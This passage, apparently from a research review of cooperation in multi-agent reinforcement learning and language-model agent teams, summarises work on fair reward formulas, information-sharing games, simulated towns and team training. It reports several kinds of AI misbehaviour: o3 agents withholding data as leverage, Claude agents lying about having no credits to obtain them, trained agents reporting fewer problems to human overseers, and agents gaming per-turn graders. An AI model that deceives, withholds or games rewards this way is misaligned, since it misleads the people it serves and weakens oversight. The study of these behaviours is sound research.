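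They tested this only in Clean Up, using seven agents with separate networks. Episodes lasted 100 steps, short enough to give agents that started near the apples an advantage. At μ = 1, the agents trained on logarithms collected about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, and all seven ate similar amounts. Agents trained on the plain sum collected about 40. Only two of those seven picked apples, and the Gini coefficient was close to 0.8.

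Training on the logarithm thus tripled the total to 120 apples. That behaviour would also score 120 under the plain sum, so the agents trained on the sum had failed to find the better outcome under their own objective. They trained for only 300,000 steps, and without shared networks a cleaner could learn nothing from the pickers' experience. Guo and colleagues, whose version of the game the experiment used, got far higher returns from a shared reward under different settings.

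The new signal probably helped because it made an agent's own results easier to detect. In the example, the cleaner's signal weights its own apples ten times as heavily as the picker's, as if the cleaner had μ = 0.1, so the cleaner can quickly learn that picking apples earns reward. As its returns catch up with the picker's, the two weights become equal. Xu and colleagues give a similar explanation, that dividing by expected returns makes other agents' rewards count for much less.

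Some extra weight on an agent's own return still helped. With Xu and colleagues' main learning method, groups at μ = 0.7 collected the most apples, and groups at μ = 1 did worst on both the total and equality. With a second, much less stable method, μ = 0.5 was best. They also point out that seven agents don't collect enough apples to make them scarce, so the experiment doesn't test how the formula would divide a resource that everyone needs.

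### A stronger learner for both formulas

*α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, provides a better comparison. Its agents update their behaviour one at a time, in random order, and each takes account of the changes already made. Some groups were trained on the sum and others on fair formulas. In Clean Up, the fair formulas distributed the apples more evenly but barely raised the total. In a harvesting game, they gave slightly higher totals and less inequality. Most of the threefold gain in the first study therefore seems to come from the weakness of the learner trained on the sum.

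Their fair formulas belong to a family with one parameter, α, which sets how strongly the objective favours members with less:

U(x) = x^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or ln x when α = 1

The group maximises the sum of U over its members. At α = 0 this is the plain sum, and as α grows without limit it approaches the minimum. In the tractor example, the first project gets 80% of the days at α = 0.5, 67% at α = 1 and 59% at α = 2.

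Higher values of α generally gave more equal results, but training became unstable when α exceeded 1. At α = 1.5, one of the two methods had sharp drops in the number of apples collected in Clean Up. Xu and colleagues explain that at high α the learning signal depends almost entirely on the worst-off agents. If one of those agents explores badly, every other agent learns from its erratic results.

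They also prove that, in an idealised version of their method, no update lowers the group's objective and the agents approach an equilibrium. The proof requires positive rewards and agents that can see the whole state of the game. It doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. In the earlier job swap, the first agent to go back to its own job leaves the other with 0. That step lowers the sum of rewards by 2, but it lowers the sum of their logarithms to minus infinity, because ln 0 is minus infinity. A fair formula therefore makes it harder for the agents to leave the swap.

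### Guaranteed returns and reserved time

Neither the sum nor the logarithm guarantees an agent any particular return. To guarantee one, a designer can maximise the total on condition that nobody's return falls below a floor. In the tractor example, each day moved to C's project takes 1 each from A and B and gives 1 to C, so the total falls by 1 for every 1 guaranteed to C. A floor of 0.1 lowers the total by 5%, and a floor of 1/3 lowers it by as much as the logarithm does. No floor above 0.5 is possible, because A and C could not both reach it.

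Caiata and colleagues instead propose reserving time for each agent. Each of N agents controls 1/N of the group's decisions, and its share goes to its favourite option. They prove that every agent then gets, on average, at least 1/N of the highest return it could have had. In the tractor example, the first project gets two thirds of the days, the same share as under the logarithm. The method also needs less information than any of the formulas, because the group only has to know each agent's favourite option, not how much the agent gains from it.

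Maximising the sum of logarithms does not guarantee each agent a share of the time. In another of their examples, agent 1 gets 1 from the first option and 0.99 from the second, while agent 2 gets 0 and 1. The sum is highest if the group always chooses the second option, so agent 1's favourite is never chosen. Reserving half the time for each agent's favourite would raise agent 1's return from 0.99 to 0.995 but halve agent 2's, reducing the total from 1.99 to 1.495.

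Reserving time for each agent's goal can even make everyone worse off. Suppose ten agents each have a local goal worth 1 to themselves and nothing to the others, but they could all work on a common project worth 0.9 to each of them, for a total of 9. If each agent's goal gets a tenth of the time, each agent averages 0.1, for a total of 1. Every agent gets the guaranteed tenth of its best possible return, but loses eight ninths of what the common project would have given it. Requiring only that each agent's return be at least 0.1 would have let the group choose the common project.

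Caiata and colleagues report that the average loss in total reward was small across 7,776 artificial cases. A small loss is easier to achieve in their cases than in the example because they drew rewards from a distribution centred on 0.5, so one agent's favourite option usually gives the others something too. They accept that reserving time can lower the total, but argue that an equal say is valuable in itself. They compare the situation to two children in a car, one of whom always gets the second-best seat while the other alternates between the best seat, in front, and the worst. Good second choices may compensate the first child, who still never sits in front.

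### Does an agent's own return matter?

A simulated cleaner that gets no apples doesn't go hungry. If a designer wants as many apples as possible, no matter which agent collects them, then the total is the right measure and an unequal division does no harm. In that case, giving up apples for equality is a loss unless the fairer objective also helps the agents learn.

The division of returns does matter if each agent stands for a person or a place. In the fire-fighting simulation, a chief's utility was the land saved in one region, and a real park service might reject a plan that let the same region burn every year, even if it saved the most land overall. Xu and colleagues give the example of a healthy person who would have to donate a kidney to a stranger if only the total mattered, because the stranger gains more than the donor loses. The argument for an equal say also applies here. Caiata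 and colleagues cite research by Lind and Tyler on a woman who left traffic court angry that nobody had listened to her evidence, even though the judge had dismissed her case. People whose agents never influence a decision might object in the same way, however good their returns.

An agent's return also matters if the agent needs it to keep running. Suppose a cleaning robot needs 5 units of fuel a day, and the river becomes polluted when the robot stops. A group that maximised its total return over a long enough period would supply the fuel even without any concern for fairness. Agents that look only a few steps ahead might not, and a guaranteed minimum of 5 units would correct their mistake. The robot's need for fuel would not justify giving it an equal share, since a sixth unit does nothing to keep it running.

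Xu and colleagues go further and call fairness a "functional necessity" for lasting cooperation, because every participant must gain from cooperating. This is plausible for participants that can leave or refuse to work, but the agents in Clean Up can do neither. A cleaner trained on the group's total reward keeps cleaning even if it never gets an apple.

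## Language-model agents instructed to serve the group

The agents in Clean Up learned to serve the group through rewards over many thousands of steps. Designers of language-model societies usually skip this training and write the group's goal into the agents' instructions. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested how well such an instruction works when agents lose nothing by helping. They told every agent to maximise the group's revenue, but some models completed less than a fifth of the tasks that simple cooperation would have allowed.

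### Ten agents with information to share

Ten agents work for a fictional company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 items of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales, and each agent starts with ten of them. An agent always has two tasks, each of which requires four random items. At the start, it lacks an average of 3.6 of the four items for each task. Once it has all four, it can submit the task for $10,000 and receive a new one.

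Agents take turns in random order. In one turn, an agent can send any number of messages and items and submit any finished tasks. An agent that sends an item keeps a copy, and a public directory shows who holds each item. An agent can also send a false value, which halves the revenue from the recipient's task but doesn't affect the sender's own.

The simplest way to cooperate is to request every missing item, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A task then takes two rounds, one for the requests and one for the submission, so ten agents with two tasks each finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this policy averaged 204, because agents keep the items they receive and sometimes already have what a new task needs. Yadav and colleagues use 204 as their ceiling.

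The rules allow a total above the ceiling, because agents can also send items that nobody has requested. If they all sent everything to everyone in the first round, each could submit two tasks in every later round, for a total of 19 × 2 × 10 = 380. The ceiling is therefore a standard for how well agents request items and answer requests. Even the best model, at 161 tasks, was far below the 380 that the group could have reached.

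Yadav and colleagues tested eight models from 2025, with five runs each. Each run had ten agents, all using the same model. Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 79% of the ceiling and o3-mini reached 50%, but o3 reached only 17%, even though it is more capable than o3-mini. Across the eight models, output had almost no correlation with general ability, as measured by ratings from people who compare models' answers (r = 0.16). With only eight models, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so there could still be a fairly strong relationship.

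o3 did only a little better in longer games, reaching 15% of the ceiling in 10 rounds and 25% in 30. Some of the better models did worse in larger groups. With 20 agents instead of 10, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 65% of the ceiling to 51%, and Gemini-2.5-Pro from 79% to 73%.

### Unwilling or unable

A group can do badly because its agents don't answer requests or because they don't ask for what they need. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, the game requests every missing item from its holders each round and the agents decide whether to reply, so low output suggests that they are unwilling to help. In the other, the game answers every request truthfully and the agents only have to ask and submit, so low output suggests that they are unable to do the work.

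| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of the 204-task ceiling. With automated replies, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for items and submit tasks. With automated requests, it stayed at 15%. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the opposite problem, replying well when requests were automated but doing badly when it had to make them itself.

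Even moderate unwillingness to share items can delay many tasks, because a task needs all its items. If an agent lacks four items and each arrives in time with probability 0.9, it can submit the task promptly 66% of the time. If the probability is 0.6, this falls to 13%.

The result for o3-mini shows that the test doesn't completely isolate unwillingness. Automating o3-mini's requests should have left it with less to do, but its output fell from 50% of the ceiling to 17%. One possible reason is that a model that can handle a few requests may lose track when there are many. An agent with two tasks lacks about seven items at first, so the automated game produces about seven requests per agent in the first round and repeats any that go unanswered.

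Records of submissions support this explanation. When the game automated requests, o3-mini submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had every item, compared with 95% in the ordinary game. Withholding items from others cannot explain its failure to submit tasks that were ready. In the ordinary game, o3 submitted only 45% of its ready tasks, but it submitted all of them when the game took over the replies. Its agents exchanged 29 messages for each task they completed. Other agents' requests may therefore have distracted them from their own goals. This resembles the larger societies described earlier, although here the requests took up attention rather than working time.

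Missed submissions explain only part of the shortfall. If o3-mini had submitted every ready task in the automated version, its output would have risen from 17% to roughly 28%. The rest of the shortfall must come from items that arrived late or never arrived. A fairer test of willingness would send automatic requests only as often as agents normally send their own.

### Bargaining over free information

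At each turn, the agents also wrote a short private note about their strategy, which they could read in later rounds. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases that suggest deliberate withholding, such as "bargaining chip". They found them in 39% of o3's notes, 8% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. Words from trade and negotiation appeared 27 times per 1,000 words in o3's notes and less than once in Gemini-2.5-Pro's.

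Yadav and colleagues conclude that these failures were often deliberate. The evidence is fairly strong for o3, because its notes, low output and results with automated requests all support this conclusion. But the search of agents' notes counted every use of "leverage", so it would also have caught an agent that planned to leverage its data to help a teammate. The notes don't explain o3-mini's results, since only 0.1% of its notes contained such phrases. These notes may also come from different games than the main results, because the runs behind them averaged 27 tasks, compared with 103 in the main results.

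Some of the bargaining may have happened because agents didn't realize that senders keep a copy of what they send. One o3 agent wrote, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." The paper's sample prompt has an instruction to "transfer" requested items but no explanation that senders keep them. An agent could have noticed that the items it sent were still on its list, but one that missed this would have thought that helping meant losing them.

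The exchange can also stop when two agents each refuse to send anything until the other does, leaving both without what they need. Either agent can raise the group's revenue by replying, whatever the other does, so agents that maximised total revenue and understood the rules would never get stuck this way. In the job swap, by contrast, neither agent could improve the total by acting alone.

### The gap between instruction and payoff

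The instruction asks each agent to maximise the group's revenue, but an agent's own revenue comes only from the tasks it submits. Yadav and colleagues call this difference the instruction-utility gap. Suppose that agent A sends an item that raises B's revenue by $2,500, a quarter of the value of a task. A's own revenue doesn't change, so A's objective rises by

0 + μ × 2,500

where μ is the weight A gives to others. At μ = 1, A should send the item, and even a weight of 0.01 would be enough. At μ = 0, A is indifferent, and any habit or passing thought can decide the matter.

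Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested agent in this game has no direct reason to withhold items. Full sharing is already an equilibrium among self-interested agents, so the game has a selfishness level of 0 in Apt and Schäfer's terms. But the equilibrium is weak because an agent that stops sharing loses nothing as long as its teammates keep sending it items.

Only the instruction gave agents a reason to help in this game, and an agent might still withhold items to get something in return or to earn more than its teammates. The prompt made earnings easy to compare by listing every agent's revenue and marking the recipient's own entry with "YOU". A language model has no numerical weight μ that a designer can inspect, so its behaviour may depend on which of these cues it follows.

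### A protocol, hidden scores and a bonus

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes, each in a separate set of runs. The first added a protocol to the prompt instructing agents to request everything they need, send what others request, and submit tasks as soon as they are ready. The second hid the revenue list. The third paid the sender $1,000 for each item it truthfully shared. The table gives the average number of tasks completed.

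| Model | No change | Protocol | Hidden scores | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 165 | 162 | 163 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 112 | 126 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 133 | 123 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 118 | 137 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 117 | 137 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62 | 75 | 64 | 68 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 42 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 25 | 14 |

The bonus had its largest effect on o3, whose output rose by 191%, to about half the ceiling. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 5%, but this could easily be due to chance, because the 95% interval around its result with the bonus extends 25 tasks on either side.

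Yadav and colleagues argue that the protocol helps models that lack skill and the bonus helps unwilling models. The results fit this division only loosely, since the protocol did better than the bonus for every model except o3, including GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, which they classify as unwilling. The protocol also includes an explicit instruction to send requested items, so it may have changed what an agent thought cooperation required as well as how efficiently it worked.

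The version with hidden scores also removed public system messages and each agent's own earlier notes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of comparison. For example, an agent that made a plan in round 3 to bargain could no longer read that plan in round 4. Claude Sonnet 4 may have done worse because it lost useful information about the group's progress, though its decline was within the margin of error.

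A small bonus for sharing is easy to justify in theory. Like the brownie points in SPIRE, it rewards the cooperative act itself. It makes sharing worth $1,000 instead of nothing to a sender who puts no weight on others' gains (μ = 0). If an item is worth $2,500 to the recipient, even a mildly spiteful sender would benefit from sharing it, as long as μ is above −0.4.

But o3 may have responded to the bonus for reasons other than wanting the money. An agent may have counted the bonus as part of the group's revenue, so that the original instruction gave it a new reason to share. It may also have taken the bonus as a hint that sharing was important. If self-interest were the whole explanation, $1 should work as well as $1,000, because it would also break the tie between sending and withholding. Yadav and colleagues tested only one amount. They could have separated these explanations by testing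 other amounts or by paying the bonus to somebody other than the sender.

### What the bonus would cost

Yadav and colleagues paid the bonuses from outside the game rather than from revenue. A task that requires four shared items earns $10,000, and its bonuses cost $4,000. A company that paid the bonuses itself would keep $6,000 per task, so it would have to raise output by two thirds to break even. Only o3 and GPT-5-mini improved by that much.

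The cost is probably lower than this, because agents keep the items they receive. An agent that completes ten tasks needs to receive about 30 of the 90 items it lacked at the start, or three per task. At $3,000 per task, output has to rise by 43%, which DeepSeek-R1 also narrowly achieved. Sending unneeded items raises the cost again, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's agents did send unrequested items when they could earn a bonus.

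With the bonus, o3's revenue rose from $344,000 to $1,000,000, of which the company would keep $600,000 to $700,000 after paying for three or four items per task. The protocol raised o3's revenue to $628,000 without any payments, so a company could do about as well by adding three lines to the prompt. For the other seven models, revenue was higher with the protocol than with the bonus, even before deducting the bonus payments. Yadav and colleagues did not test the bonus and the protocol together.

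Whether these payments are a real cost depends on whose welfare counts. If one company runs all ten agents and pays them in points, it spends no money. If it pays real money to the agents' outside owners, its profit falls by the same amount the owners gain. For the company and the owners together, the payments cancel out, and only the extra tasks matter.

### Welfare after paying for incentives

In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) work out how such payments affect total welfare in evolving populations. They measure welfare as the population's total payoff minus the institution's spending. Their agents are simple and tend to copy others with higher payoffs. In one of their games, a cooperator gives up c so that another player gains b, as in the gift game. The institution spends θ on each cooperator, who receives aθ,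 where a is the efficiency of the reward. At a = 1 the reward is a pure transfer, below 1 some of its value is lost, and above 1 the cooperator receives more than the institution spends.

Each cooperator then adds to total welfare

b − c + (a − 1)θ

The gift creates b − c, the reward adds aθ, and paying for it subtracts θ.

Cooperators do as well as defectors only if the reward is at least c + b/(N − 1), where N is the population size. The second term arises because a cooperator can't meet itself, so it has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector does. With c = 1, b = 3 and N = 100, the reward must be at least 1.03. The table shows the smallest sufficient reward and the welfare each cooperator then adds.

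| Efficiency a | Smallest payment θ | Welfare added per cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.06 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3.43 | −0.40 |

At a = 0.3, even the cheapest scheme that makes cooperation worthwhile is worse than letting everyone defect, which yields 0, so the best payment is zero. At a = 1.5, it is better to spend more than the cheapest scheme requires, because each additional unit of spending adds half a unit of welfare.

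At a = 0.5, cooperation is worth paying for, but a designer can demand too much of it. The smallest reward that keeps the population cooperative for a share ω of the time satisfies

aθ = c + b/(N − 1) + ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / (β(N − 1))

where β measures how strongly players favour copying those with higher payoffs. Suppose that β = 0.1. Cooperation for 90% of the time then requires a payment of 2.50, and each cooperator adds 0.75, for an average of 0.67 per player over time. Cooperation for 99% of the time requires a payment of 2.99, and the average falls to 0.50. Both payments are the cheapest for their targets, but the stricter target costs more than the extra cooperation is worth.

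Nguyen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but they add up welfare only until everyone in the population behaves alike, so a population that takes longer to settle has more time to accumulate welfare. In a population of 100 with a pure transfer and very strong copying, a payment just above the level that makes the two behaviours equally profitable appears about 40% worse than a payment at exactly that level. The higher payment wastes nothing and makes cooperation more likely to take over, but it looks worse because the population settles sooner and welfare after that point isn't counted.

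The welfare measure stops counting once everyone cooperates, which also affects the comparison between rewards and fines. A fine reduces welfare both by lowering the defector's payoff and by costing the institution money. For populations of 100, the formula favours rewards over equally efficient fines unless the efficiency is below about 0.09. But the measure omits the main advantage of fines, which is that an institution has nobody left to fine once everyone cooperates, whereas it would still have to pay every reward.

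*Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much the same group, used the same measure for populations in which anyone can meet anyone. When rewards were pure transfers and copying was strong enough, the payment with the highest welfare also minimised cost once cooperation was profitable. When transfers gained or lost value, the highest-welfare and lowest-cost payments differed. The paper also simulated 10,000 agents on a grid, each playing with its four neighbours. The institution paid cooperators only while they made up less than a certain share of the population. Among schemes that produced similar levels of cooperation, the one with the lowest cost did not always have the highest welfare.

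These models assume that a reward motivates an agent by exactly as much as it adds to the agent's welfare. This assumption can fail for language models, because a bonus that exists only as a number in the prompt may change o3's behaviour without making anybody better off. A designer should therefore first find out how small the bonus can be and still change behaviour, and could test this directly with Yadav and colleagues' game.

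### A town that ran out of energy

GPT-5-mini, which reached 39% of the ceiling in Yadav and colleagues' game, also took part in a much longer experiment. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at Emergence AI placed ten GPT-5-mini agents in a simulated town for 15 days, and all ten were dead by the end. The agents had more than 120 tools, which let them talk, write, vote, trade and commit crimes. The company also ran separate towns with other models.

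Akkil and colleagues write that these agents "act but do not coordinate". The agents published 12 posts, cast no votes on proposals and recorded about one relationship out of a possible 90. They may have had many private conversations, but the published measures show little sign of an active community. Press accounts have presented them as agents that cared too much about cooperation. According to Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), all the agents discussed plans for cooperating while none earned what they needed to survive, but Akkil and colleagues don't describe such discussions. IFLScience quotes the team as explaining that the agents failed to take actions related to survival.

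The agents also had strong individual incentives. Their energy fell constantly, and the prompt included warnings that empty talk would use it up faster and, in capital letters, that they would die if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. The prompt listed survival and personal fulfilment as part of each agent's "ultimate goal", and instructed it to do what was best for itself, the community, the city and the universe. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a later study of rules in simulated societies, likewise describes the agents as independent, each with its own profile and goals.

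The deaths therefore aren't evidence that agents neglect themselves when their only goal is to serve the group. If anything, they show that a stake in its own survival doesn't protect an agent that fails to act on it. Agents in this town also needed others' votes to earn grants, so even a purely self-interested agent would have had to take part in the town's affairs.

Other models had very different results with the same roles, rules and starting credits. All ten agents survived in the towns run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, while all ten Grok 4.1 Fast agents died within four days amid violence and arson. Three agents survived in a town that mixed the four models. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and report that the overall pattern stayed the same, but they give detailed figures for only one run of each and don't say how many runs they did.

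The Claude town shows a drawback of giving agents a personal need that others can meet. Some agents that still held credits told their neighbours they had none and would soon shut down, and asked for one. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such false claims in the town's accounts. There were fewer separate incidents, because the same claim made to five neighbours counted as five. An agent that wanted only to help the group would have had no reason to lie, since a credit it didn't need was worth more to someone else.

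The experiment did not vary the agents' stake in their own survival. Researchers could test whether that stake helps by running the same town with two prompts, one of which asks agents to protect only the community, and comparing how many survive. They could also add a short protocol, such as a rule to seek a grant whenever one is available and to recharge before energy runs low. A protocol doubled GPT-5-mini's output in the information game, so it would be a natural first remedy for the town, where agents using the same model failed to look after themselves.

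## Language-model teams trained on one collective reward

In the information game and the simulated town, the language models had only a written prompt instructing them to cooperate. A developer can also train language models on their team's results, so that behavior that helps the team becomes more common. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) at the company General Reasoning trained teams of up to nine agents this way, and gave no agent credit for its own contribution.

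### The same lesson for every agent

Each attempt at a task begins with one agent, the chief executive, which reads the task and decides how many specialists to hire and what each should do. It can hire up to a limit drawn at random between zero and eight. The specialists work at the same time in a shared set of files, post to a message board, and can read the full record of what any teammate has done.

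All the agents are copies of one model with 120 billion parameters. They differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and done during the attempt, so training one role changes every other role too.

The program scores each attempt by adding up everything the team earned and comparing the total with other attempts at the same task, 16 in all. Suppose the 16 attempts average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and one team scores 65. That is 1.5 standard deviations above average, so every token (a word or part of a word) that any agent on the team wrote gets a training signal of +1.5, including the tokens of a specialist that did nothing useful. An idle specialist on a team that scores 40 gets −1. Over many attempts, idleness becomes more common only if teams with an idle specialist tend to score above average.

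The reward is mostly the task's own score, such as the proportion of tests that a program passes. Zarov and colleagues also deduct points from the whole team when one agent makes a faulty tool call. They deduct more when the chief executive hires fewer specialists than the limit allows, which encourages large teams even where they don't help.

Each attempt also has a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. Only rewards earned within the limit count. Without the limit, a slow team and a fast team with the same final score would earn the same reward, so working in parallel would bring no advantage.

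### Leads, reviewers and offers of help

Over 200 training steps, the agents became more attentive to one another. The share of attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% towards 60%. The share with at least one peer review, meaning a message that evaluates a teammate's work and gives a verdict, rose from 40% to 67%.

Part of this increase comes from longer attempts, whose average length grew from 1.3 to 2.5 hours. If teams had kept making offers at the same rate, the extra time would have raised the share with an offer from 10% to about 18%, so most of the increase in offers reflects a change in behaviour. The same calculation for peer review gives about 63%, close to the 67% that Zarov and colleagues observed. The tokens spent on reviewing per hour more than tripled, which is better evidence that reviewing became more common.

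Some reviews clearly helped. In a mathematics task, the chief executive doubted one step of a proof and asked a specialist acting as critic to check it. The critic found a counterexample, and the team submitted another specialist's proof, which got full marks. But the figures for offers of help don't show how many teammates accepted the offers or benefited from them.

Training also changed the division of labour. In software-building tasks, the share of hires with the title of lead engineer grew from about 1% to 11%. Leads made twice as many calls to production tools as other specialists, and only 6.5% of their calls were for coordination, compared with 31% for the others. Early in training, 71% of opening plans split the program into components and gave each to a different agent. By the end, only 36% did, and about half had one agent write the program while others tested and reviewed it.

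### How much the extra tokens explain

A team with up to eight specialists outscored a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher (p = 0.03). On a test of olympiad-level proofs, the team scored 39.0% and the single agent 23.8%. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the team scored 41.6% and the single agent 48.3%. Zarov and colleagues also ran two other models in the same system without the collective-reward training, and both did worse as teams than alone. The training therefore taught the model something about working in teams, though perhaps only how to use the message board and other tools.

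A team also writes several times as many tokens as one agent. Zarov and colleagues tested how much this matters by making a single agent keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team. In another comparison, eight agents worked on the task without communicating, and the same model then picked one of their answers. The table gives simple averages over the 14 benchmarks on which the researchers tried all four arrangements.

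| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 52.2% |
| One agent with as many tokens as the team | 55.9% |
| Eight separate agents, with one answer chosen | 55.5% |
| Team with up to eight specialists | 56.3% |

The team scores 4.1 points higher than one agent, and the extra tokens alone give 3.7 points, about nine tenths of the team's gain. Zarov and colleagues report a lower share, four fifths, but they include only benchmarks where the team had beaten the single agent, which favours the team.

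The clearest benefit of working together is speed. Excluding delays caused by busy computers, a single agent took about three times as long as the team with the same number of tokens, and the eight separate agents took 1.8 times as long. But more specialists weren't always better. On the olympiad proofs, the team scored 45.2% with a limit of four specialists and 39.0% with a limit of eight.

### Games with individual payoffs

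Zarov and colleagues also tested the model at different stages of training in games it had not been trained on. In a public goods game, each agent decides how many of its tokens to put into a common pot, which grows before the agents share it. A contributed token is worth more than one token to the group but less than one to the agent that gives it up.

The agents contributed about half their tokens at step 50, 81% at step 100 and 31% at step 150, then recovered to about half by the end. When they could punish one another, they contributed 94 to 97% throughout. Much of this higher cooperation came from an individual incentive, since an agent with μ = 1 would contribute everything whether or not punishment was possible. From step 150 on, nobody contributed in the last round in 71% of games, compared with 23% at step 100. Similarly, the SPIRE agents defaulted more as the known end of their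 team's work approached.

The stag hunt tests trust by having each of eight agents choose between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if at least six take part, and catching a hare, which guarantees 4 tokens. Everyone does best if all hunt the stag, but an agent that joins a hunt with too few others gets nothing. The share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful rounds out of three fell from 2.97 to 1.47.

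This fall doesn't show that the agents became selfish. If each of the other seven chooses the stag with probability 0.56, independently, at least five of them do so only 34% of the time. An agent that counts only its own tokens should then choose the stag only if a successful hunt pays it at least about 12. But hunting hares is a bad equilibrium for welfare-maximising agents too, like the job swap, because if everyone else hunts hares, an agent that switches to the stag lowers the total by 4. The agents' written reasoning fits this account. As training went on, they mentioned the safety of the hare more often but did not use more explicitly self-interested language.

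In another game, two of eight crew members had to leave a shelter and die so that the air would last for the others. Early in training, too many volunteered. At step 200, in 2 of 30 games, the agents drew lots, but most of those drawn declined to go and nobody replaced them. The air ran out because everyone deferred to the group. One agent picked by lot wrote that it was "Happy to go if the group thinks I should", but stayed.

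The agents' concern for their team also did not extend to outsiders. In a game between two teams of four, agents could keep their tokens, use them for their own team, spend them against the other team, or put them in a pool that benefited all eight. Spending against the other team fell from 56% of tokens to about 2%, then rose to 10 to 12%. The shared pool never received more than 1%.

A collective reward does not necessarily make agents willing to cooperate in general, because agents that share one reward never have to choose between their own reward and the group's. A specialist that spends an hour fixing a teammate's bug, for example, loses no reward. A model that cares about its teammates and a model that only tries to raise the task's score would therefore behave alike in training, and training would reinforce both equally. They could behave differently in a game that gives each agent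 its own tokens, because the second model may treat those tokens as the score to raise.

The results don't show that the collective reward caused the changes. The mix of tasks changed during training, and in trading and betting tasks, Zarov and colleagues used a formula that makes agents avoid large losses, which could have taught them to prefer a guaranteed hare. They did not test a model trained on the same tasks without teams. Contributions also rose and fell within a single training run, so the final level may depend partly on when training stopped. In two of three safety scenarios, the agents' reporting of problems to human overseers declined persistently, although they still refused harmful actions.

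### When one agent does almost everything

A shared reward had a much worse effect in a smaller team. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, an earlier system in which two agents solve mathematics problems together. A planner proposes each step, and a reasoner carries it out. Both run on the same model with different prompts, and both learn from whether the final answer is right.

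In one problem, the team had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner did the calculation itself but overlooked the second E and got 2,520. The reasoner returned a blank, then copied 2,520 as the final answer. The correct answer is 1,260. In a later version of the system, the reasoner did its own counting and got it right.

To measure such laziness, Zhang and colleagues hid one agent's message from the model and checked how much this changed its predictions for the next message. Before training, both agents' messages influenced its predictions. The reasoner became lazy during training, with its influence dropping almost to zero while the planner's grew. The team's accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%.

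Zhang and colleagues trace this to the training formula, which averages the signal over the turns of a dialogue. If one correct solution takes two turns and another takes six, each turn counts for 1/2 in the short dialogue and 1/6 in the long one. Training therefore reinforces each turn of the short dialogue three times as strongly. Dialogues with blank or copied replies were shorter in the first 20 training steps, so the formula would favour them.

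This explains less than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They write that the shorter of two wrong dialogues gets a smaller penalty, but the same division makes the penalty on each of its turns three times as large. The formula favours short dialogues only if they are right more often than other attempts at the same problem. If they are right equally often, the stronger reinforcement and penalties cancel on average.

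Their remedy removes the averaging and adds two signals for individual agents, each weighted a tenth as much as the signal for the final result. The first, an influence signal, is meant to reward a message for changing what comes next. It averages over messages with nearly the same meaning so that wording matters less. (The order of subtraction in the printed formula would reward messages for having no influence, but this is presumably a mistake, because influence rose in training.) Unlike a difference reward, the influence signal doesn't measure whether the change improved the team's result. The reasoner can also discard its earlier work and start again, and the second signal rewards this if it makes the model more confident in a right answer or less confident in a wrong one.

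The table shows average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | One agent | ReMA | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.7% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

At every size, the original team did worse than a single agent, and the repaired team did better than a single agent. But Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their teams with a single agent that wrote as many tokens. In the Avalon tests, extra tokens explained most of a similar advantage.

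They also tested the 7-billion-parameter model with one part of the remedy removed at a time. On four benchmarks, it averaged 50.0% with the full remedy, 45.0% when training still averaged over turns, 43.6% without the influence signal and 47.2% without restarts. This supports their claim that the averaging did harm, even though their theorem doesn't fully explain why. But some of the benchmarks are small, and one has just 30 problems, so its drop from 20.0% to 13.3% is only two problems.

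More individual feedback was not always better. When Zhang and colleagues had a separate model grade each turn of the original system, training collapsed within about 30 steps. They think the agents learned to get high grades instead of solving the problems.

### Frozen helpers and collaboration bonuses

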